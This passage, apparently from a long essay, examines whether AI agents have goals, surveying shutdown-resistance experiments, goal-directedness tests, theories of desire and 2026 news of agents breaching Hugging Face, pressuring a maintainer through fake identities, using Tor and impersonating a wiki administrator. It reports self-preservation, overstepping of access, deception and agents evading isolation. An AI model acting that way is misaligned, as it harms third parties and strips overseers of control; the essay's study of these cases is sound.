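A low MEG score can mean that a system does not pursue the goal or that it lacks the skill to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

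Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give a height of 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds a tower of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Because the score is relative to the model's own abilities, a clumsy model that uses its abilities fully can score 1, which is higher than the score of a skilled model that uses only some of its ability.

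The tests used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, with a random error of around 10% each time. Everitt and colleagues first measured each model's ability on separate parts of the job, such as estimating the height of a single block. They then gave it whole jobs: building the tallest tower, dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and carrying out such a plan while some actions failed and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted the work.

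Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. In a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well short of what it was capable of.

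Everitt and colleagues queried these models in March and April 2025. They could not properly test the reasoning models of the time, which often made up the results of their own actions. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The method also measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model that measured each block once may have been following something it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short.

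A low score is not necessarily a fault. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles limit how far one should pursue a goal; for example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. The GPT-5.5 agent that reported its shortfall was less goal-directed towards its budget task than the GLM-5.1 agent that took the credits.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for goals inside a model as well as in its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), they had OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B move through simulated mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance. If a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key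 in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues then trained separate programs to read the model's internal numbers. These programs could reconstruct a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the agent's upcoming moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This makes it harder to argue, as critics of the intentional stance might, that the goal exists only in the observer's interpretation. The useless key is a reason for caution, though, because it shows that a system can steer well towards its goal and still be repeatedly diverted by something irrelevant.

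### The shutdown experiments of 2025

The best-known evidence that agents resist being switched off comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, in more than 100,000 trials. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

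The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials, according to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. When the user's message told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4 needed much stronger wording:

| Instruction in the user's message | Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| Allow a shutdown | 72% |
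| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Put it above literally any other instruction | 2% |

According to the summary of Palisade's study, language models interfered with being shut down up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. A reader quoted this figure under a Human Progress essay in which Maarten Boudry had called today's language models completely indifferent to being shut down. The summary also reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. That is surprising, because the system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank the user's. *The Law of Stop* concludes that even a firm instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh. Whether people can stop a system also depends on what the surrounding program lets it do and who controls those permissions.

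These rates show that language models are not always indifferent to a shutdown, at least in their behaviour. They don't show why the models behave this way, and the reason matters for how worried people should be.

### Conflicting instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were confused about what their users wanted. The user had asked for the maths problems to be solved, and a shutdown would prevent that. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes how they built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed it one step at a time, with about 1,000 runs of each version:

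| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with a note on how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The first two rows overstate the model's resistance, because anything other than immediate compliance counted as a failure, including trying to submit its answers early. When the model did not comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or save its work.

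The last two rows distinguish valuing staying on as a means from valuing it as an end, which MacDermott and colleagues' measure cannot always do. A model that valued staying on for its own sake should have resisted the threat to wipe it or a shutdown after the work was done, but Gemini resisted neither. The clarified instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

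This is strong evidence against a robust survival drive in those three models, but it doesn't prove that they would always comply. If a model fails in none of 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. Google DeepMind did not report testing Grok 4, the model that had resisted Palisade's instructions the longest. One of Palisade's researchers later agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said that Palisade had never claimed otherwise.

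Rajamanoharan and Nanda classed the result as a sign of accident risk, in which ambiguous instructions lead to harm that nobody intended, rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda. This is partly reassuring, because people can write clearer instructions, but they have to foresee the conflict first. One reader argued in the comments that a model which obeys a specific instruction to allow shutdown may still have reasoned that staying on would help it, and that developers cannot write such an instruction for every harmful action that might be useful. One of the investigators replied that the experiment shows reasoning about one task in one situation, and gives no further evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

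Both positions can be right, and neither supports the reassurance. A system that resists shutdown only because it would otherwise leave its task unfinished is behaving like Russell's coffee robot. If ambiguity explains the results, the experiments match what he predicted without any fear being involved, and the danger depends on how often people give capable agents tasks that conflict with being stopped.

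### Newer models and genuine requests

A model may also have a good reason to ignore a request to stop, since the request could be fake. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, therefore gave agents a way to check whether a request came from an authorised operator. They inserted six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each of 150 recorded programming and computing jobs and tested seven models, for 63,000 trials.

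The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials on the three sets of jobs. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Many rates were much higher without the means of checking. On that same set, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5% and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%.

Reasonable caution explains part of this difference. When Biyani and colleagues planted unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents had to read, Fable 5 wrongly stopped for only 1 of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. But caution doesn't explain all of it, because 61% of the failures in jobs taken from real developers' conversations came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common reason models gave on those jobs, at 26%, was that the task came first. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, but these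 are consistent with a drive to complete tasks.

The newest rates are far below Palisade's, but the two tests differ too much to conclude that models have improved by that amount. Even at a rate of 1%, a company running a million agents could expect about 10,000 failures if each agent received one request.

### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and colleagues offer a different account of why a chatbot might talk or act as if it wanted to survive. A language model has learned from text written by people and mostly about people, so when someone addresses it as a person, it continues in that role. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that nobody should be surprised if the character it plays has a survival instinct. On this account, the system is playing an entity with an agenda but has no agenda of its own.

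Boudry gave much the same answer when the reader cited Palisade's figures. He wrote that a model that resists shutdown under one wording and complies under another has no stable aim, and that its behavior is closer to role-play than to self-preservation. The reader answered that if a model can care about anything, such as getting an answer right, it makes sense to say that it also cares about not being shut down when it prevents a shutdown to finish its work. If all of this counts as role-play, the term doesn't distinguish the shutdown cases from the rest of the model's behavior.

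The role-play account predicts that dramatic cues should matter. A character in a story about a machine fighting for its life should resist harder when it learns that it will be wiped. Gemini did not, and in the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, adding an existential threat lowered the rate of shortcuts by only half a point. The model may instead be playing a diligent assistant who always finishes the job. That fits the evidence better, but it predicts nearly the same behaviour as a drive to complete tasks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* also focuses on models before reinforcement learning, and concedes that it is unclear how far such training affects the comparison.

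Role-play would make the behaviour less dangerous if the model played its part only in conversation, or if developers could reliably choose the part. In an agent, the program carries out whatever actions the character names, such as sending an email, and these actions have real effects. Boudry partly agrees, saying that a system that cares about nothing can still do a great deal of harm, and he warns against giving such agents access to one's computer and bank accounts. He denies only that their behaviour amounts to the stable, long-term planning that taking over the world would require.

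### How much a few striking cases can show

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The paper urges scheming researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

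Thorstad notes that Palisade's shutdown study used a single task in which no significant harm could occur, and that resistance persisted after clear instructions mostly in one of the thirteen models. He accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too. But he thinks the evidence doesn't support the further claim that models would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

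The criticism that researchers rely too much on anecdote applies less to this work than to a single alarming transcript. Palisade ran many trials and reported rates, Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed one feature of the test at a time, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared matched versions of each task. The criticism that the theory is weak is harder to answer, because researchers can find wordings that produce or remove a behaviour but cannot yet predict which situations will produce it.

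Criticism of this kind makes it harder to generalise from the behaviour with confidence, but it does not make the behaviour less dangerous. If small differences in wording change the results, then a test in which a model complied is also a poor guide to what it will do in an untested setting.

### Emotions that affect behaviour

If agents pursue goals, something like emotion might be driving them. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for it inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Using stories the model had written about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions, they found a characteristic pattern in its internal numbers for each emotion. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), similar emotions have similar patterns, and the main differences between patterns correspond roughly to how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. Artificially strengthening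 a pattern, a technique called steering, changed what the model preferred and how often it misbehaved.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) notes that the term does not imply subjective experience.

Others doubt that the patterns represent emotions even in this limited sense. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) proposes that they track situations instead. People tend to use the language of desperation to describe a man who faces arrest and has no job or money, so a pattern that responds to such predicaments will look like a pattern for desperation. *World Properties without World Models* reports that much simpler statistics can reproduce part of the evidence. Lists of numbers that represent each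 word by the words found near it were enough to identify the emotion in a text, even with every text that named the emotion removed. Nobody would credit such lists with emotions, so this result weakens the argument that relies on reading emotions off the model's internal numbers. It does not affect the steering results, because a list of word statistics has no behaviour to change.

Steering shows that the patterns help cause what the model does, but not that the model feels anything, because a cause of behaviour need not be felt. Raising the weight that a chess engine gives to king safety makes it play more cautiously, and nobody concludes that it feels anxious. A developer who finds that a "desperation" pattern makes misbehaviour more likely has good reason to watch for that pattern, whether or not the model feels desperate.

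Whether such a pattern could be evidence of feeling depends on what consciousness requires. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, find that a person's verdict on current language models depends as much on which theories they favour as on how they read the evidence. Someone who thinks the right kind of computation is enough for feeling could give the emotion patterns some weight, while someone who thinks feeling requires a living body would give them almost none. Both would still have to expect the same behaviour from the model.

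## When it is correct to say that AI does not want anything

Whether the code-repairing agent wants its tests to pass depends partly on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge for it if she has to wait, enjoy the thought of it and keep thinking about it. These tendencies usually occur together in people, but a machine may have some without the others, so the answer depends on which of them makes a state a desire.

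### What theories of desire imply for a machine

The most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. This is too broad, because a woman who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter. Philosophers often add belief to the definition, so that people desire an outcome if they are disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe found a problem with this version too. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault may start to serve that way without wanting to double-fault.

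A chess engine wants to win according to the simple version, but according to the stricter one it does so only if its scores count as beliefs about which moves lead to a win. The case is stronger for the code-repairing agent, because it tries very different things depending on what it finds wrong. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that agents built from language models plausibly have beliefs and desires, and so may have a welfare of their own. Critics reply that these agents' behaviour and design both give reason to doubt this.

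On pleasure-based theories, by contrast, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in seeming to have it and displeasure in seeming not to. Galen Strawson defends this view partly because he thinks desire requires consciousness. He also thinks that a creature that could feel pleased but could never act would still have desires. If he is right, a chess engine that feels nothing has no desires, however well it plays, and we can't know whether a trained agent has any until we know whether it feels anything.

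In *Desire* (2006), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder describes a third answer, that reward-based learning is the essential feature of desire. On the version Schroeder defends, a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive such learning. In the human brain, the system that releases dopamine drives this learning, and Schroeder treats pleasure as one of the system's effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the odd consequence that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them or doing anything to get them.

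On this theory, a chess engine written by hand has no desires, because it does not learn. An engine that taught itself by playing millions of games, with winning as the reward, is at least a candidate for having them, even if both engines play exactly the same moves. A language-model agent is harder to classify. During training, a separate program usually runs the tests and works out the reward, so it is debatable whether the agent itself represents success as rewarding. Developers then normally stop changing the model's internal numbers before releasing it. On a strict reading of the theory, any desire would end at that point, although the agent would go on repairing code as before.

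The word "really" in the claim that AI does not really want anything can also be read as separating "genuine" desires from other desires. Some philosophers who think that welfare consists in getting what one desires count only genuine desires. They exclude certain compulsions, because satisfying them does not seem to make anyone's life better. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* considers the possibility that genuine desires require a connection to experience even if desires in general do not. If so, an unconscious agent could want its tests to pass without genuinely wanting it.

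The denial is therefore correct about an unfeeling machine on a pleasure-based theory, and hard to defend for the agent on an action-based one.

### The argument from evolution

The best-known argument that AI does not want anything is based on the origin of human drives. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Maarten Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress, writes that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". He adds that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect. Yann LeCun's point that AI had no need to evolve a survival instinct is part of the same argument.

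Pinker's example of women shows that intelligence does not bring a desire to conquer, but people use it to argue for more than that. Women object to being killed as much as men do, and Boudry adds in a footnote that they have a survival instinct and will not let others tamper with their goals. A machine could likewise resist correction without wanting to dominate anyone.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry blames much of the confusion on the word "goal". Evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and come with a deep impulse towards self-preservation, whereas software has narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no notion of a self. Boudry writes that a language model nobody prompts will sit there "impassively until the end of time". Boudry thinks that most stories of AI domination start with goals of the software kind and then treat them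 as if they were the drives of evolved creatures.

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich have also argued that AI evolves the way dogs did, with people deciding which systems get to "reproduce" and selecting for friendliness and obedience. Three biologists and AI scholars who warned of "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* objected that developers will be able to judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry answered that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. This is a fair answer to the claim that domestication requires understanding, but it is less reassuring about the results, because breeders who selected for tameness still sometimes got dogs that bit people.

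Boudry's distinction is largely right about today's systems. No language model has a history like an animal's, and models behave very differently across contexts. But the picture of a model waiting impassively is less accurate for an agent in the middle of a task.

An AI without a self-preservation instinct is not necessarily safe, because it can still protect itself to finish a task. Boudry replies that chess engines do not resist being switched off, and for more complex systems he recommends goals that apply only while the system is running and remain subject to further instructions. Developers might also set the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. This is sensible advice, but it makes safety depend on whether developers build these safeguards and whether they work, which the absence of evolutionary drives does not guarantee.

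### Whether deception needs a stake

Boudry applies the same reasoning to lying. In biology, he writes, deception means sending false information for the benefit of one's own survival or reproduction, and the deceiver need not be conscious. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings doesn't know what it is doing, but the markings help its genes spread by fooling predators. A released language model gets no comparable benefit, since its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Boudry therefore thinks that models produce only the appearance of deception, much as a chatbot that declares its love produces only the appearance of romance.

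The contrast is weaker during training. If graders reward answers that look correct, and some of those answers are confident bluffs, training will make bluffing more common. It will do so because the bluffs misled the graders, much as the moth's markings became more common because they misled birds. Boudry could reply that no creature's survival is at stake, and by his definition he would be correct, but that would not reduce the loss to a customer who trusted one of the bluffs and lost money.

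In the Human Progress essay, Boudry discusses a test in which Claude, playing an email assistant at a fictional company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled plans to replace it. He finds the set-up ludicrous, with every detail of the prompt pointing towards blackmail, but he also writes that a model's ability to slip into role-play "functionally equivalent to deception" is a genuine concern.

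### Purposes of one's own

In a November 2026 paper in *Mind & Language*, Shea defends a more careful form of the denial. He argues that AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, whereas purposes in nature arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", in a way that is absent from current AI systems. His criterion is where a purpose comes from, so by his account a machine does not acquire its own purposes merely by becoming more skilled.

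When a trainer decides that a dog should fetch sticks, the trainer rewards it with food. Food already mattered to the dog, which would look for it even without a trainer. Developers also choose the tasks and rewards when they train a model, but the model had no earlier need that the reward satisfies.

Others put the same point in terms of life. Egbert, a researcher quoted in the University of Auckland's *Could AI develop goals of its own?* (2026), describes an agent as a system "for which events and things matter". The philosopher Tom Cochrane, in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), traces the goals of living beings to the processes that keep their bodies going. He grants that AI agents form complex and unexpected sub-goals, but says these have no meaning apart from the aims of the people who instruct them. He compares the sub-goals to a footballer's run past a defender,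 which would be mere activity if nobody were trying to score.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, makes this boundary harder to draw. Patrick Butlin argues that a system gets goals from a history of learning in which the later consequences of its actions shaped what it does. The image classifier AlexNet has no such history. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and training simply corrects each label. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, does have one. It used a rule that passes credit back from a reward to the earlier actions that made the reward possible:

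error = R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the system's current estimate of the total reward from taking action a in situation s. R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that picking up a key gives no immediate reward but leads to a situation with an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the system's current estimate for picking up the key is 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The system raises that estimate, and after enough games it fetches the key because doing so leads to later rewards.

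Butlin counts such a system as an agent, even after engineers have stopped its learning. He does not count a language model that has only learned to predict text, because its predictions in training never affect what it reads next. But developers now also train language models by reinforcement on long tasks, in which each action changes what the model reads afterwards, and this seems to meet his condition. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that we can reasonably go further and describe a system as acting for reasons if it uses a model of its surroundings to look ahead.

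Butlin and Shea can both be right. Butlin builds on Shea's earlier view that natural selection and learning from feedback can each give part of a system a function, because each preserves the part for its effects. A machine's learned behaviour can therefore have a purpose, and in a later paper Shea asks whose purpose it is. His answer has to account for people also acquiring aims through rewards that others control. A child may come to care about good marks because parents praise them. Presumably this aim counts as the child's own because it grew out of needs the child already had.

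None of this establishes whether the machine is safe, as one of Butlin's own examples shows. Engineers could record what an agent trained by reinforcement learning does in each situation, then train another system to copy it by giving it the recorded action as the correct output each time. On Butlin's account, the copy is not an agent, because its training did not depend on the consequences of its actions. But it would behave the same way, so if the original had learned to delete other people's files to make room for its own, the copy would delete them too.

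Several writers on the dangers of AI assume that its purposes are imposed from outside. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes language agents that a human user gives an objective in ordinary language. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, despite its comparison with a bed, treats the goals an AI system forms along the way as something people have to manage.

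### Language models and the frame problem

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the most ambitious recent argument that AI does not want anything, because it tries to draw a good deal of reassurance from that claim. Heylighen starts from the fact that a living thing must constantly rebuild itself and dies if it stops. Natural selection gave organisms internal checks that act before a threat kills them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen thinks that values began with such checks.

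A language model does not maintain itself. It produces answers for people, and data centre staff look after its electricity and cooling. If the power failed, he writes, the model would stop without trying to restore it. Its goals come from its users, and it can form goals of its own only as steps towards theirs. He concludes that language models have no autonomous goals, no feelings and no motive to dominate anyone.

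This argument convincingly explains why a model has no interests like an animal's, but as a prediction about behaviour it works best for a chatbot that answers a question and stops. An agent with access to the computer it runs on can act to keep itself running if its task depends on that, and some agents have done so in experiments.

Heylighen's other argument relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of an action's possible consequences are relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could examine them all, so a machine that tried to judge everything by its contribution to one goal, such as making paper clips, would never finish calculating. It would also have to plan for every obstacle, including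 termites, rust and meteorites.

Heylighen argues that language models avoid the problem because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, and human values come with that knowledge. He puts the probability that a model asked for the most productive possible paper-clip factory would propose human flesh as a raw material at zero.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove his conclusion. Chess engines cannot examine 30⁶⁰ sequences either, yet they pursue checkmate very successfully by discarding bad lines and estimating how good the rest are. An agent also doesn't need a list of all possible obstacles, because it can deal with each one as it arises. The agent that took 500 credits from another team's budget only had to find a way around one shortage.

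The claim about human values is also weaker than it looks. Heylighen thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts would include criminal plans, but crime novels are full of them. Boudry expects models trained on the same material to lie and manipulate, because the people who wrote it do. Reinforcement learning then makes any behavior that earned a reward more likely, whether or not a human author would have found it plausible. Learned common sense is a good reason not to expect the paper-clip story to come true literally, but it doesn't reliably prevent a model from taking ordinary shortcuts that earn a reward.

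Heylighen himself thinks language models can cause harm. He says AI systems have a real version of the problem faced by King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and could then no longer eat, because they can exploit loopholes in whatever measure their designers chose. He also imagines a model that tries to help a user who is about to lose a job by finding compromising information to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks training can prevent such obvious wrongs, though he admits that people can get round the safeguards. He thinks the main problem is an AI that harms others while serving its user.

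### Imposed purposes and viruses

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents pursued the goal they were given, passing a test, in a way that nobody intended. According to a reader's comment on Boudry's essay, they stole login details, used many short-lived computing environments to avoid detection and moved their operation between public services over a weekend. Information Age's article links to an account of the incident as its example of an AI forming unexpected sub-goals.

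Cochrane may be right that breaking into Hugging Face had no meaning apart from the test, but the company still had intruders on its servers. Similarly, a footballer who knocks a defender over on the way to the goal has still knocked somebody over, whatever the purpose of the run. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability for AI agents, observes that advanced systems already take goal-oriented actions that no human conceives or authorises. An agent can act entirely for somebody else's purpose and still do things that person would have forbidden.

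Like Davies, Boudry gives the example of a virus, which may not "want" to kill you but can still do great damage. He uses it to support banning the release of AI agents that copy themselves, so he does not treat the absence of wanting as a protection. But by his own standard a virus's genes have interests, because they compete to spread, so the example does not show whether something with no interests or purposes of its own could do as much harm. The Hugging Face agents are a better example of this, because on Boudry's account they had no evolved interests, and on Shea's they had no purposes of their own.

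### What the absence of evolved drives makes less likely

These arguments do give people reason to expect less hatred and ambition from AI. People hate rivals, traitors and those who have humiliated them, all of whom matter to an animal that has to compete for mates, food and rank. An AI needs neither hatred nor ambition to finish a programming task. Boudry objects to comparisons between AI and European conquerors, and to the economics writer Noah Smith's hope that AIs which had subjugated people would treat them as well-kept pets. He asks why a machine would want to rule anyone or keep pets.

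We also have less reason to expect such a system to keep trying to survive after its task. An animal fights for its life whatever else it is doing, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted being shut down after its task. Clear instructions about stopping may therefore work on such a system, even though they would fail with a frightened animal.

In Gowers's formula, the arguments lower the probability that an AI will aim to cause human deaths, but hardly affect the probability that it will cause them as a side effect. Russell compares people living alongside a superintelligent machine to gorillas living alongside people. Boudry counts this among the misleading analogies with evolved species, but people endangered gorillas without hating them, just as the dam builders didn't hate the ants.

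An AI's lack of selfishness can itself cause harm. Heylighen argues that developers and users select AI systems that please people, which makes these systems the opposite of rivals. But a chatbot that agrees with everything may encourage a user's delusions. He writes that chatbots have already drawn some users further into paranoia and psychosis, and others to suicide.

### What would weaken the denial

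Boudry's case depends on software having narrow goals that change with the context, so it would be weaker if agents kept the same goals for long periods and across many tasks. One reader objected in a comment on his essay that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this span doubles roughly every seven months. For the seven-month figure, *How to Count AIs* cites a 2025 measurement by the evaluation group METR of the length of tasks that agents complete half the time, and adds that later data suggest four months. Task length would grow about 3.3-fold in a year at the seven-month rate and 8-fold at the four-month rate.

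An AI can work on a long task without having a lasting aim. An agent that works on a bridge design for a month and then stops had a narrow target for that month. The claim that AI doesn't want anything would be harder to defend if the agent kept pursuing the bridge after its user had cancelled the project. Boudry can also cite Eric Drexler's observation that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that exist only for the length of a task, with no lasting entity behind them.

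Engineers nevertheless have a reason to make agents more consistent. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, notes that someone who wants both food and social standing has to balance them fairly stably, or will gorge at the buffet and then regret it. The more complex an agent's means of choosing and controlling its actions, the greater the danger that one action will undo another. Shea concludes that anyone designing AI agents will have to give them ways to keep their goals coherent. If designers succeed, their agents would lose some of the inconsistency that Boudry relies on when he calls current agents a "hot mess".

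Heylighen's argument would be weaker for a system that had to keep itself running. He does not restrict feeling to biological organisms, and he suggests that researchers may be able to simulate the evolution of self-maintaining networks. An agent that had to earn the money for its own servers, and shut down permanently if the money ran out, would have something like the flow of resources that he says a language model lacks.

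Some researchers are trying to produce drives on purpose. *Artificial Id* (2026) reports that an adaptive drive can arise in a system whose controllers receive no task-specific objective. It attributes agency, in a narrow sense, to the continuing population of controllers and their bodies rather than to any one controller. It proposes joining such a drive to a general-purpose reasoning system and keeping the result within a permanent alignment boundary. The experiments test neither the combined system nor the boundary.

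Copying under selection would be the most serious change, as defenders of the evolutionary argument say. In the Human Progress essay, Boudry accepts, as he says Pinker does, that the picture would change if AI systems had to compete in a Darwinian contest without human supervision. He mentions "Robotic Park", Pedro Domingos's idea of millions of robots fighting for control of a fenced-off factory, where the winners reproduce. Boudry thinks AI is more likely to go feral by accident, as domestic animals do, by escaping and then multiplying.

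A small advantage would be enough. Suppose that one copy in 1,000 happens to be slightly better at avoiding deletion, and that this variant leaves 10% more copies per generation than the ordinary kind. After n generations, the ratio of evasive copies to ordinary ones is:

ratio = (1/999) × 1.1ⁿ

The evasive copies are in the majority after 73 generations, and after 145 only about one copy in 1,000 is ordinary. This can happen without anyone intending it or any copy feeling anything. If people find and delete a fifth of the evasive copies in each generation, the 1.1 in the formula becomes 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the variant dies out. This is Boudry's distinction between domestic and feral evolution, and it depends on people being able to tell which copies to delete.

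Boudry also finds some hope in evolution, because parasites almost never wipe out the populations they live on and viruses often become less deadly over time. But a parasite does badly if its hosts disappear, whereas a self-copying program needs only computers and electricity. At present it would depend on people to maintain both.

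## Denials in news coverage and what readers infer from them

In 2026, many reporters used the word "rogue" for AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers while working on tasks their developers had set. In August, the New York Times wrote of "A.I. bots going rogue and independently spearheading a cyberattack". The law professor Deven Desai quotes that phrase in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) and objects that only humans go rogue. Other critics made the same objection that autumn, around the time the Associated Press told writers that AI systems do not want anything. The critics disagreed about how worried readers should be.

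### What the agents did

Glyn Moody's Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes three major incidents. The best known is the attack on the software company Hugging Face, which METR investigated. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had broken out of their sandboxes, the closed-off environments where developers test software. Instead, 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them had worked together on the attack. On the main message board METR studied, the agents left more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

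The second incident happened while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several made-up identities to press one of the project's real maintainers to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get round some restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

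In the third, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks together. They made some edits under an administrator's name. One trick was an account name that looked the same as the administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e".

Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait but obscures important issues. According to the headline of the same article, increasingly concerned researchers are calling for AI development to slow down. He can hold both views without contradiction, because the fake identities and the 70,000 messages are alarming whatever the software that produced them is called.

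### Holding companies responsible

Most of these critics object to "rogue" because it draws attention away from the companies. In *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), Anika Collier Navaroli describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi to play a game, having learned on an earlier trip that the password needed only a last name and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment or attained superintelligence, and Navaroli finds it just as absurd to describe software this way. She argues that journalists add to the problem when they borrow the companies' humanlike language, which she thinks hides the flaws that people have designed into these systems.

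The example also supports the prediction that this child will get online at another hotel with the same kind of password, whatever the staff there would call it.

In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) takes "rogue" to mean independently deciding to do something prohibited. He argues that OpenAI's agents did not do this when they got into Australian and US government databases, because nobody appears to have prohibited it. OpenAI had sent them to collect fairly mundane data, and they turned to hacking techniques when they had trouble getting it. Higgins denies that AI can think for itself or take independent actions, but he also writes that without proper restrictions, agents will try to complete such tasks "using whatever means are available". A reader who believed all this would still expect an agent to look for another way in when a website blocked it.

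Higgins is less convincing about the remedy, which he calls easy. He writes that OpenAI could have disallowed hacking and told its agents to find the information without getting into private servers. He thinks the company's failure to do this suggests that it wanted to see what the agents would do, but it may not have foreseen the problem. A prohibition is also less reliable than he implies. In the office tasks that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues set, some agents took forbidden shortcuts when the official procedure could not succeed. The agents in the Hugging Face attack got round the barriers meant to isolate them, and the AI Security Institute's agent got round network restrictions. An engineer whom Higgins interviewed told him that giving AI the right amount of access is "extremely difficult".

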